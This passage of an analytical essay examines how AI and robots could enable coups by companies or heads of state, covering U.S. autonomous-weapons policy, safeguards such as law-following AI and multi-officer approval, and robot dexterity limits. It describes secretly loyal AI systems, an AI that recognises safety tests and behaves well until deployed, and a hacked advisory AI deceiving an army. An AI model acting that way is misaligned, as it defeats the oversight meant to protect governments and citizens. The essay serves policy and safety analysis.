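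The state's response depends on four steps, and noticing the force is probably the one most likely to succeed. Large factories need land, electricity and deliveries, so a government can see them even if it isn't looking for a plot. The exception is Forethought's fast version, in which a small arsenal might be enough to seize power.

Understanding what the robots are for is harder, because a general-purpose robot has many innocent uses. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about software in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user who is selling something from one who is stealing passwords, because each task is harmless by itself and the danger comes from how the attacker combines them. An inspector in a robot factory could face the same problem, since every machine might have a lawful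 purpose and the plan to use them together might exist only in the owner's instructions.

The weakest step in this view is the assumption that the government would agree to act. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have hobbled the American state, so unilateral executive action often looks like the only way to get things done. A government that has to move fast therefore depends heavily on the president. If the president favours the company, that leaves slower methods such as lawsuits and legislation, which Forethought expects a company to outlast. The company's owner would know this, so a friendly president would weaken deterrence as well as the response.

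Estimates of how long the state would have to act depend on the starting point. Sceptics tend to count from the first factory, which would give the government years. Forethought counts only the breakout time, which might be months. Both estimates can be right about the same company, but for most of those years it would have committed no crime, and officials would have to intervene because of what it might do later.

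Deterrence also works only on people who are already considering a coup, and the plotters Forethought considers most plausible start with more modest aims. An owner who only wants to sell robots has no reason to stop building them. By the time he thinks about using them against the government, he may already have enough.

### If progress is sudden

Much of the sceptical case assumes that institutions will have time to react. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is less sure, and wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that an AI model might train its own successor within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with a model below the frontier. If such systems then improved themselves quickly, a government might still be debating the previous year's technology.

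In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said that researchers were nowhere near self-improving AI, but that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it arrived. By July 2026 Narayanan was taking seriously the companies' stated aim of building it, and presented his framework as correct "unless and until" some such break occurs. He doubts that self-improvement would be that break. He argues that a system might count as having built its successor when it had only tried many small adjustments and kept the ones that worked. Even a real leap in research ability would leave obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials of a new treatment often take.

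*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that even a slow transformation by AI could differ in kind from those brought by earlier technologies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose dates for automated coding appeared earlier, accepts that there is a physical bottleneck. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that robots and infrastructure will be the main constraint once AI matches people at thinking, but he expects a rapid economic transformation to overcome it.

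*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. This shows how fast sales of AI delivered over the internet can grow, but it is little evidence of how fast anyone can build a factory. However, a company with that much money could buy many existing factories.

### What evidence would settle the factual disputes

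Several of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence could narrow them before any crisis.

| Question | Evidence for the sceptics | Evidence for Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Does automated AI research give one company a decisive lead? | Rivals a few months behind still have nearly equal systems | The same few months leave rivals' systems far weaker |
| Does better AI speed up physical development? | Prototypes and new production lines take about as long as before | Companies with the best AI reach mass production in a fraction of the usual time |
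| Can robots replace the witnesses? | Factories still need many staff and outside suppliers as output grows | Output grows while the number of people involved, including repair crews, falls close to zero |
| Can inspectors recognise preparation? | In blind trials, they pick out the factories that testers have set up to resemble preparation | They miss those factories, or accuse just as many innocent ones |
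| Can a government act in time? | In realistic exercises, agencies secure a site before a company could convert it | The agencies are still seeking authority when the conversion would be complete |

The loyalty of a future president is a question of fact too, but nobody can test it in advance. The best available evidence is how officials enforce the same rule against companies that support the government and those that oppose it.

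None of these tests would settle whether a government should seize a robot maker before it has broken any law. Narayanan and Kapoor want a strong justification for any government measure that acts on anticipated harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. Seizing the company at that stage by emergency order would do both. The argument from visibility relies on a government willing to do this, but a government with that power could also use it against a company that had planned no coup.

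## The view that the greater danger is the state's own leaders

A president can ask the legislature to pay for an army, while a company would have to build its own and then hide or explain it. Heads of state and senior officers already buy weapons lawfully and command the people who use them. If machines replaced those people, a leader could acquire an obedient automated force without breaking any law until he used it against the rest of the government.

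History partly supports this view. Soldiers and sitting leaders have often seized power, whereas Davidson knows of no private group that has done so with its own weapons. But those soldiers and leaders all needed human followers, so the record is better evidence of who tries to seize power than of who could do it with machines.

Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. It does not rank them, but it associates them with different methods. A company executive is best placed to build a secret loyalty into an AI, because he controls how it is made. A head of state needs less secrecy. He is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he can openly demand that their machines obey him, and the demand will sound reasonable.

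Davidson also describes how democratic backsliding might lead to a coup by an elected leader. He told 80,000 Hours that an American president cannot quickly remove the constitution's limits on his power lawfully, because amendments need supermajorities in Congress and among the states, and senators face election only every six years. A popular president who found this too slow might use his existing powers to push through a careless automation of the army, and then use the army to seize power.

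### How a weapon comes to obey one person

A flawed command structure can arise without anyone planning a coup. The first military AI systems do limited tasks under close supervision, so it makes sense to build them to obey their operators. Wiblin points out that guns and tanks don't refuse orders either. If an order is illegal, the operator is to blame. In 2025 Forethought wrote that all existing military AI worked this way.

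As the machines become more autonomous and each operator directs more of them, they still obey the chain of command. In the United States, that chain runs from the operator up through a series of superiors to the president. Eventually there may be nobody between the president and the machines he depends on. Machines that always obey the chain of command will then carry out an illegal order from him.

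Leaving legal liability with humans does little to prevent leaders from seizing power with an automated force. With such a force, only the plotter and perhaps a few technicians face punishment, and they have already accepted that risk. If they win, they will control the prosecutors. Liability deters ordinary war crimes better, because the state that punishes them usually still exists afterwards.

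Forethought expects armies to understand the importance of a sound command structure, but thinks they might deploy a flawed one anyway. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurries to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority, and the robots obey some illegal orders. Davidson adds that a leader who wanted too much control over the army could use such an emergency to insist that there was no time for safeguards.

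### What rulers have to fear from their own soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes police, intelligence services and armies as a link between a government and its people. If a government antagonises these forces, or does too much harm to the population they come from, they may overthrow it or let someone else do so. They can also refuse particular orders, either as an institution or individually. Automation weakens both restraints, because machines have no personal ties to the population.

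Even uncertainty about what soldiers will do restrains a ruler. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson and Wiblin discuss how new rulers facing mass protests after a coup may hesitate to order their troops to fire on civilians, because the troops might turn on the rulers instead. Machines that simply followed instructions would remove that doubt.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about a gradual loss of human influence that requires no plotter. They compare a state that runs on AI to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. Their argument is also relevant to executive coups. A legislature might approve each stage of automation for a good reason, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival, and by the end have removed the soldiers it relied on for protection.

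Political scientists call the measures that rulers take against their own armies "coup-proofing". A ruler might divide the armed forces into units that watch one another, keep a separate guard near the palace, and promote relatives over abler officers. Such a guard can protect a ruler, as Niger's did in August 2026 when it held out against the mutineers. But coup-proofing can make an army worse at fighting, because its commanders are less able and rival units coordinate badly. The guard can also turn on the ruler, as it did in Niger in 2023, when its commander led the coup that brought the country's present rulers to power.

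Machines seem to offer loyalty without these drawbacks. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if a government manages to control them, don't build their own power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of conviction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), citing the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, argues that a fully loyal automated army and police force would free a dictator from depending on a coalition of supporters, who can now desert or overthrow him. An autocrat who expects his generals to betray him therefore has a stronger motive to automate his forces than a leader who trusts them.

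A ruler with a fully automated army would, however, depend on whoever built and updated the machines. He could not check for himself whom they would obey, and a supplier might have secretly designed them to obey someone else or kept the ability to switch them off. A cautious autocrat might decide that human troops commanded by a relative were safer. Nobody knows which he would choose, because no ruler has yet had the option of a fully automated army.

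### How far automation has gone

Drones already cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A drone with a remote pilot still depends on a person who can refuse orders, so the figure is limited evidence about coups.

American plans go further. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. Under the doctrine, a human currently initiates each action, but the new text describes possible systems in which AI would initiate actions while humans monitor them. It also says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select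 or strike targets by itself.

The department is also changing who manages these weapons. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a post to manage unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that the project's leaders want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind requires legislation, but they wrote that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not provide it.

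None of this is evidence of a plot. The command's announced job is to build machines for the rest of the military, which differs from controlling them all in action. But the command would concentrate the decisions about design and purchasing that determine whom the machines obey.

### What the rules require

American military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders, but it gives them no defence for carrying out an order that they knew, or any ordinary person would have known, was unlawful. A machine has no duty to refuse such an order unless its designers build one in.

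The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). These duties fall on people, an arrangement Davidson worries armies will keep for too long. They also concern the conduct of war, whereas plotters could use armed machines to keep legislators out of their chamber without firing a shot. Outsiders can't easily tell how the Pentagon applies the policy. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about specific weapons.

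President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for a review every year, to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

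*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet, says that AI in service must be steerable, controllable and accountable under the "Constitutional chain of command". Such a rule helps against a rogue colonel, a hacker or a company with a secret loyalty. Whether it helps against a president depends on whether "Constitutional" means that machines must refuse an order that violates the constitution, or merely that they must obey the officials the constitution puts in charge. The developers of a weapon will have to choose one of these meanings.

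The memorandum also limits what companies can do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use, and that accountability lies within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that contracts must stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. That would make it harder for a company attempting a coup to cripple the army, but it would also stop a company from withdrawing its AI from a president who was attempting one.

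Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes a ban on using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and says commanders and agency heads are accountable for following it. The ban would matter in a slow slide towards autocracy, but again it relies on punishing people after they break it.

The Pentagon is trying to buy technology faster. In January it adopted what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a "wartime-speed" programme for AI. In June the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. A later order on counter-drone weapons, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS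 Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, gives lawyers about ten days to review each weapon and requires officials to justify any refusal in writing. The order shows how urgency can make it easier for an official to approve a weapon than to stop it, though there are good reasons to deploy drone defences quickly and the order does not change the law on using them.

Police and border agencies may matter as much as the army in a domestic seizure of power. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to arrest or search people solely on the basis of AI output. But under a revised policy, its chief AI officer can waive such prohibitions if the officer documents the reasons and stays within the law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A president would therefore need to pressure only one official to remove a safeguard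 that no other law or policy required.

Wiblin suggests that Congress would stop this from going too far, because it controls military spending and does not want to be overthrown. A Senate panel approved draft rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls their path through Congress uncertain and describes the House version as more deferential to the Pentagon. Legislators would also have to agree on which weapons to cover, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. Davidson expects people to raise the alarm, but not necessarily to win the argument. Someone who suspects a secret loyalty may have no proof, whereas a foreign rival's military buildup is visible to everyone.

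### Weapons that refuse illegal orders

One of Forethought's main proposals is to train AI systems to follow the law, which would include refusing to take part in a coup. Wiblin raises the objection that commanders would never accept this. During a war, they would not want a weapon that paused to check whether an order was constitutional and might wrongly refuse it.

To see why they would worry, suppose an army's machines receive 100,000 lawful orders a day and wrongly refuse one in 10,000. That makes ten wrongful refusals a day, any of which might lead to deaths. Coups are so rare that almost every refusal a commander saw would be a mistake.

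The objection is weaker if the machines check only a few kinds of order, such as those to use force at home against legislators, judges or election officials. If ten lawful orders a day triggered the check, the same error rate would produce one wrongful refusal about every three years. The real error rate would probably be higher, because these orders would include the hardest cases. But a delay outside a parliament is easier to tolerate than one in an air battle.

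Even a narrow rule requires legal judgement. South Korea's constitution would have given a machine grounds to refuse orders against the legislature in 2024. The judgement would be much harder if a disputed election produced two rival presidents, each backed by a court. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write a justification good enough to persuade the machines.

Davidson replies that human soldiers already have both qualities that commanders want. American troops fight effectively, and he thinks it would be very hard to get a battalion to seize the White House. He sees no reason why AI could not have both qualities too, and thinks it might even resist coups better than people do. Soldiers committed to democracy might still support a coup if the government seemed corrupt and failing. Designers of an AI system aren't bound by human psychology, so they could in principle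 make it refuse more reliably.

Davidson claims only that this is possible, provided the technical problems are solved first. One point in its favour is that testers could put an AI system through thousands of simulated coups before any army used it, which nobody can do with a battalion. But a secretly loyal system might recognise the tests and behave well until it was in service. Copies of one system also share its flaws, so a false legal argument that would convince only some officers might convince every copy.

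### Splitting control

Forethought also proposes that no one person should control enough military AI to carry out a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several senior officers, and judges might have a veto.

How well this works depends on how many approvals an order needs. Suppose a plotter has a 30 per cent chance of winning over any one officer, and each officer can be reached 90 per cent of the time when a lawful order is urgent. If the officers are independent of one another, the chances are as follows.

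| Approval needed from | Plotter gets enough approvals | Enough officers are reachable for a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, with no substitute | 30% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 22% | 97% |
| All three | 3% | 73% |

Requiring two of three officers to approve an order protects modestly better against a plot than relying on one officer, and it blocks fewer urgent lawful orders. Requiring all three protects much better against a plot but would block more than a quarter of urgent lawful orders. An army could require two approvals for foreign wars and all three for force at home.

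The officers' independence matters more than their number. If a president chose all three for their loyalty to him, his chance of getting all three approvals could be close to his chance of getting one. If he could dismiss anyone who refused, he could keep appointing replacements until all three agreed. Requiring all three approvals therefore works best when at least one approver is outside the executive, such as a judge or a legislator from another party.

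### Using several suppliers

An army could also obtain its AI from several independent developers. The Trump administration already wants agencies to adopt models from multiple suppliers. Forethought recommends using several developers mainly as a defence against secret loyalties, but it would also reduce the chance that one software flaw lets a hacker into every weapon.

Buying robots from several suppliers offers no protection if a president openly requires every supplier to build robots that obey him, because he would then control them all.

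More suppliers are not always safer, even against secret loyalties. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With five suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 23 per cent, although the chance that all five are is negligible. Five suppliers are still safer than one if a fifth of the force cannot carry out a coup. But Davidson thinks a tenth might be enough if the rest did nothing. The other suppliers' machines would therefore need instructions to resist, which would require them to judge which side was acting lawfully.

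Davidson points out that a second developer would also let an army use one independently built system to audit the other. An army with only one advanced system could not trust that system to investigate itself, and might have to train a replacement from scratch without its help. But Forethought expects that a developer far ahead of its rivals could become the main supplier and the only organisation with the expertise to check its own work. The army might then depend on that developer even if it nominally had several suppliers.

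### Who can change the machines

A leader planning a coup would try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought hopes that some would survive because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The American government has since weakened that hope by ordering agencies to drop companies that keep restricting its use of their AI. The order does less to weaken Forethought's other arguments, which are that removing a safeguard can alert people who would lose power, and that some leaders might never consider a coup unless they already had the means.

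Wiblin extends the idea of law-following weapons to a country where machines hold most of the military power. If that happened, the machines would have to be able to refuse orders from anyone, including the company that made them, but not be so rigid that society could never change its laws. Davidson suggests making the constitution their highest authority, or letting them accept a fundamental change after verifying that a very wide group of people agreed to it. Wiblin gives 90 per cent of citizens as an example.

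Either version would need strict control over software updates. Engineers would have to keep repairing and retraining the machines, in most countries under the defence ministry's direction. If the president could order a change to the machines' loyalties without anyone else's approval, he could remove their ability to refuse an illegal order before giving it.

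## What a coup force must do, and what robots can do today

An armed machine that obeys one person is useful to a plotter only if it can do the work that soldiers would otherwise do. Seizing a government can be over in hours and may involve only a few buildings, but holding a country takes years of guarding, arresting, repairing, delivering and nursing. Drones and wheeled robots could help with a seizure even though they have no hands. Much of the work of holding a country needs hands, and robots' hands are still poor.

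### How few soldiers it has taken

Military coups have usually involved only a few hundred troops, as Baynham explains in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* (1986), so even a small army can stage one. Scholars who watched African states become independent around 1960 missed this, and expected little political trouble from their armies partly because the armies were so small. The table below combines Baynham's figures with one that Forethought cites for Ghana in 1981 and the Turkish General Staff's figure for Turkey's failed coup of July 2016.

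| Coup | People who took part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Congo (Léopoldville), 1960 | 200 | Succeeded |
| Ghana, 1966 | 500 | Succeeded |
| Dahomey (now Benin), 1967 | 60 | Succeeded |
| Ghana, 1981 | 10 | Succeeded |
| Turkey, 2016 | about 8,500 | Failed |

Turkey's plotters had 17 times as many people as Ghana's did in 1966, as well as dozens of tanks, but loyal soldiers and civilian protesters defeated them. The plotters made up about 1.5 per cent of the Turkish armed forces. Ghana's 500 were 5 per cent of an army that Baynham puts at 10,000, or 3.4 per cent by Robert Dowse's count of 600 officers and 14,000 other ranks. On either count, the rest of the army could have crushed them if it had chosen to fight.

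The headcounts leave out everyone who helped by agreeing or doing nothing. Ghana's plotters announced on the radio that the army had acted with the police, a force of about 14,000 by Dowse's figures. In Dahomey, President Soglo, himself a general, had tried to use army units to break strikes. Major Kouandété disliked this and turned his units against Soglo. If other officers shared his resentment, they had little reason to rescue the president from 60 paratroopers. Forethought lists other reasons why the rest of an army may stay out, including fear of bloodshed, threats to key people, apparent popular support, and confusion that lasts until it is too late to act.

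The successful coups also took place in young states, where, as Baynham stresses, civilian institutions were weak compared with the army. These coups show that a tiny force can be enough, but a few selected successes cannot show how often such a small force fails.

An automated force might need greater numbers than these. In Singh's account, as War on the Rocks summarises it, both sides in a coup want to rule an intact country, so they are reluctant to use much force and the losers usually surrender or flee. Soldiers who would hesitate to shoot their comrades have no such reason to spare a drone, so a company that sent machines into a capital might meet much heavier fire than 60 paratroopers would. Its machines would not flee out of fear, but that would help only if enough of them survived.

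### Where the figure of 10,000 drones comes from

Davidson gave his figure of "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones" when Wiblin asked him on the 80,000 Hours podcast for the smallest set of robots that could stage a coup. He reasoned from past coups in which a few battalions took symbolic targets, arrested politicians and kept other units from interfering. The figure is best read as a guess that thousands might be enough, rather than the millions Wiblin had suggested, because Davidson did not calculate it from the size of a capital, a list of tasks or the abilities of any particular drone.

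The guess assumes that AI would accomplish much of the coup without force. Davidson imagines a system so good at political strategy that it builds alliances and makes the plotters look stronger than they are. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the plotters hardly need robots, because most of the army relies on the same AI system for advice. A group of officers hacks the system so that it tells everyone the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, then secures the main government buildings without serious opposition. 10,000 drones would be more than enough if AI could deceive an army that thoroughly, but might be far too few if soldiers phoned one another and found that most of them were still loyal.

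The estimate also leaves out how long drones can keep flying. Suppose a small drone can fly for half an hour and then needs an hour and a half to recharge. Only a quarter of the 10,000, or 2,500, could be in the air at once. If the plotters also lost 5 per cent of the drones on each flight, about 5,400 would be left after a day of twelve flights each. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the plan depends on a quick surrender. A government that held out for several days would face a rapidly shrinking force unless the plotters could replace their losses.

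The estimate also does not explain who would make the arrests. A drone can follow a politician, threaten her or kill her, but it cannot put her in a car. If she ignored it and walked into parliament, the plotters would have to kill her in public or reveal that the threat was empty. The paratroopers of 1967 could have physically detained her. A drone force would therefore probably need some people or ground robots too, and Davidson's figure does not include them.

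The number of people required depends mainly on how independently the drones can act. Keeping 2,500 in the air with one pilot each would take 7,500 pilots in three shifts, nearly as many people as joined the Turkish attempt. Any of them could report the plan or refuse to take part. If one person could supervise 100 drones, the plotters would need only 75 people, about as many as took part in Dahomey. In both cases they would also need technicians. A coup of this size with very few people therefore requires drones that can navigate, choose what to do and coordinate with one another while a human does little more than watch.

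### What the war in Ukraine does and does not test

Drones are estimated to cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which is good evidence that machines without hands can kill on a large scale. Ukrainian units also use wheeled and tracked robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and have fitted some with guns. But people still steer most of these machines remotely, and others load, charge and repair them. Infantry still hold positions. So the war shows what drones can do for an army with plenty of people, but not that they can replace those people.

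A front line is also a poor model for a capital city. Near the enemy's trenches, a drone pilot can treat almost anyone who moves as a target. In a city, the plotters would want their machines to distinguish a minister from her driver, and a crowd leaving a football match from one coming to defend parliament. Mistakes would harm the plotters more than an army at war, because each one might persuade undecided soldiers to resist.

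Human-shaped robots might replace soldiers better than other machines do, if their hands can work the doors, vehicles and weapons made for people. A humanoid that can march but can't reliably turn a key would offer a plotter little more than a cheaper wheeled robot. Foundation, an American start-up, is developing a humanoid called Phantom for military as well as industrial use.

### Holding a country of 50 million

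Davidson told 80,000 Hours that plotters who had automated only the army would still face uproar and a country at a standstill. Controlling a hostile population would take far more than a few hundred people.

Counter-insurgency planners use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, a country of 50 million would need 1,000,000 personnel. Davidson's 10,000 drones would be 1 per cent of that number, even if each drone could do everything a soldier does.

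The rule is contested, and it does not fit Ghana, which had about 8 million people in 1966 and would have needed 160,000 personnel. The new rulers managed to govern with an army of between 10,000 and 14,600 and about 14,000 police, or between 3 and 4 for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate a country of 50 million would need about 150,000 to 180,000. The likeliest explanation is that the rule applies to populations in which many people fight back, and most Ghanaians did not. The number of machines a new regime needed would therefore depend partly on how many people it had angered in taking power.

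Machines could reduce either figure by working longer hours. A person who works 40 of the 168 hours in a week is on duty 24 per cent of the time, so a force of a million has about 238,000 people on duty at once. The table gives the number of machines needed to match them, on the generous assumption that a working machine is as useful as a working soldier.

| Share of the week that each machine works | Machines needed to match 1,000,000 people |
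|---|---|
| 24% | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 476,000 |
| 80% | 298,000 |

Because the drones in the earlier example spent three-quarters of their time recharging, a force would need almost as many of them as it would people. A wheeled robot that could work 80 per cent of the time would cut the number needed by 70 per cent. But if one technician could keep 20 such robots running, 298,000 robots would need about 15,000 technicians. The ruler would depend on these technicians much as earlier rulers depended on soldiers, and a strike by them could disable the force within weeks.

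Machines might also carry out orders that soldiers would hesitate to follow. Baynham writes that armies throughout the world are reluctant to act against their government's domestic opponents, because officers learn to see defence against foreign enemies as their main job. In Uganda, many officers resented an order to subdue a traditional king, the Kabaka, and his palace guard. Military rule also tends to split the army. Once officers have broken the taboo on politics, Baynham argues, soldiers begin to identify with their own generation, region or political friends instead of their superiors, and some of them stage the next coup. Soldiers removed Soglo, for example, though he was a soldier himself. A ruler who really controlled his machines would avoid both problems, and might need fewer machines than soldiers.

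Other differences would increase the number of robots needed. Soldiers and police learn a lot by talking to people, and residents may be less willing to confide in a robot. People who would not attack a young conscript might be willing to break a machine. A human soldier can guard a gate, search a house and carry a stretcher in one day, whereas a regime might need a different kind of robot for each task. If three specialised robots had to replace one soldier, the 298,000 in the table would become almost 900,000, and most of the saving would be gone.

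### Which jobs need hands

Whether one robot could replace a soldier depends on what that soldier does. The table lists the main kinds of work a new regime would need and the physical skills each involves.

| Work | Physical skill it needs | What machines without hands could do |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding buildings and roads | Watching, blocking the way, making threats | Most of it |
| Patrolling | Crossing streets and rough ground; indoors, opening doors and climbing stairs | Most outdoor work, little indoors |
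| Detaining people | Gripping, searching and moving someone who resists, without killing them | Almost none of it |
| Running services | Handling varied tools, spare parts, goods and patients | Driving, carrying and monitoring |
| Maintaining the machines | Finding faults and replacing worn or broken parts | Charging and routine checks |

Guarding is the easiest of these tasks for machines because it changes little from hour to hour. A wheeled robot with a camera can watch a gate, and an armed one can threaten anyone who approaches. But a guard at a ministry also inspects bags, lets in repair workers and helps a colleague who has collapsed. A robot without hands would leave those things undone or need a person beside it.

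Detaining people is harder for robots than killing them. An officer making an arrest constantly adjusts his grip as the person twists, to keep hold without breaking an arm. A regime whose robots could not do this could only watch its opponents or shoot them. Some rulers would accept that limit, but mass killing could drive a resentful population to take up arms, and the regime would then need more robots.

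Services require the widest range of skills. Software might plan a hospital's rota or predict which transformer will fail, but somebody still has to change a dressing or fit the new transformer. The work also differs between sites. An old water plant, for example, may have pumps of several ages and makes, with undocumented repairs.

Davidson suggests that a regime might manage without robots that can do manual work. He told 80,000 Hours that "a million drones" could follow individuals to make sure they did their jobs. Wiblin adds that people who see no hope of resisting may carry on working anyway. The regime would then use machines for surveillance and threats, and rely on people for work that needs dexterity. This is speculation about machines that do not exist, but it is a serious objection to the idea that robots' clumsiness would protect a country from dictatorship.

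Forced workers still have some power. An engineer watched by a drone can work slowly, deliberately misdiagnose a fault or not report that a bearing is about to fail, and detecting this would take an engineer's knowledge. A regime with very capable AI might have that knowledge, but it would still have to replace any engineer it imprisoned. In a country of 50 million, one million drones could follow only one person in fifty, or fewer while some recharged. The regime would have to concentrate on the people whose work it needed most, and these would often be the hardest to replace.

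### The sense of touch

A regime that wanted to replace those workers would need robots with much better hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the best-known case against expecting them soon in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. His research group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and a company he later founded sold thousands of them to factories. He now sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt legged ones, though the people predicting a humanoid boom have even more money at stake.

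Robot hands have changed little since the mid-1960s, when researchers developed the two-fingered gripper, whose fingers move together and apart. It is still the dominant design, and one German manufacturer sells more than a thousand varieties. Suction cups are the other common type. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made fingers with joints strong and durable enough for industrial use. Videos show humanlike hands performing a particular task well, but the skill does not carry over to other tasks.

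Brooks thinks the main thing missing is touch, and he describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she repeats the task after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles several times at the box, fails to pick up a match fallen on the table, struggles to turn another the right way round, and takes four times as long to light one. She could still see the match and feel the forces in the rest of her hand, so only the loss of feeling in her fingertips slowed her. According to research Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors of one sensitive type, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

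Two films of one person illustrate what robots need but don't measure it, and they can support a less gloomy conclusion. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked all 168 hours of the week would do as much as a person does in 42 hours. That would be fast enough for sorting parcels or assembling simple parts overnight, but too slow for holding a struggling prisoner or stopping a patient's bleeding. Slow robots could therefore take over some of a country's factory work long before they could staff its prisons and hospitals.

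### Learning from videos

Many companies building humanoid robots hope to solve the problem by collecting data, since that worked for language. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up, and trains its Optimus robot on the recordings. Figure, another American company, also plans to teach its robots from videos of people. Brooks objects that a video records where the fingers went but not what they felt or how hard they pressed.

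Brooks supports the objection with three earlier successes of machine learning, in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem, although people often say these systems learned everything from raw data. Speech systems usually split the sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems keep neighbouring points together and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, as parts of an animal's visual system do. Language models begin with text cut into common words and parts of words. People have spent a long time learning to record and send sounds, pictures and words, but they have no comparable way to record a touch and play it back, so engineers don't yet know what to feed the learning system.

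Brooks adds that companies may be teaching robots the wrong kind of skill. The usual method learns a rule for turning current sensor readings into the next movement. People often seem to follow a plan with several stages, using touch to adjust it as they go. Someone lighting a match, for example, grips it so that she can turn it round before striking it.

Brooks's own essay gives a good reason to be cautious about this argument. Before large language models, most researchers expected that a machine would need some experience of the physical world to use language well. Brooks, too, was surprised when models trained only on text managed it. Enough data could turn out to replace touch as well, even though experts have considered it essential. For example, a robot might use a camera in its palm to see an object slip. But the match films are at least direct evidence that sight alone is a poor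 substitute for touch in humans, who have far more practice at using their hands than any robot has.

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, describes current training in more detail. An operator guides a robot through an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the results. This has brought real progress on messy tasks such as folding towels, which can crumple in countless ways. But the operator usually cannot feel the forces at the robot's wrists, has little control over individual fingers and gets no sense of touch. Judging from videos, Holson estimates that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel but would not be for handling a key or a syringe.

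Holson proposes fifteen tests based on things an eight-year-old can do. In one, a robot must hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand. Tests like these are more informative than a company's film of a robot in a tidy room, because a humanoid can look impressive when somebody has arranged the objects, chosen the best attempt or guided its arms off camera. Brooks notes that Figure's own videos showed rooms much less cluttered than an ordinary home. An investigator judging whether a robot could replace workers would want to know how often it succeeds with unfamiliar objects and rooms, how often a person steps in, and how long it runs before something breaks.

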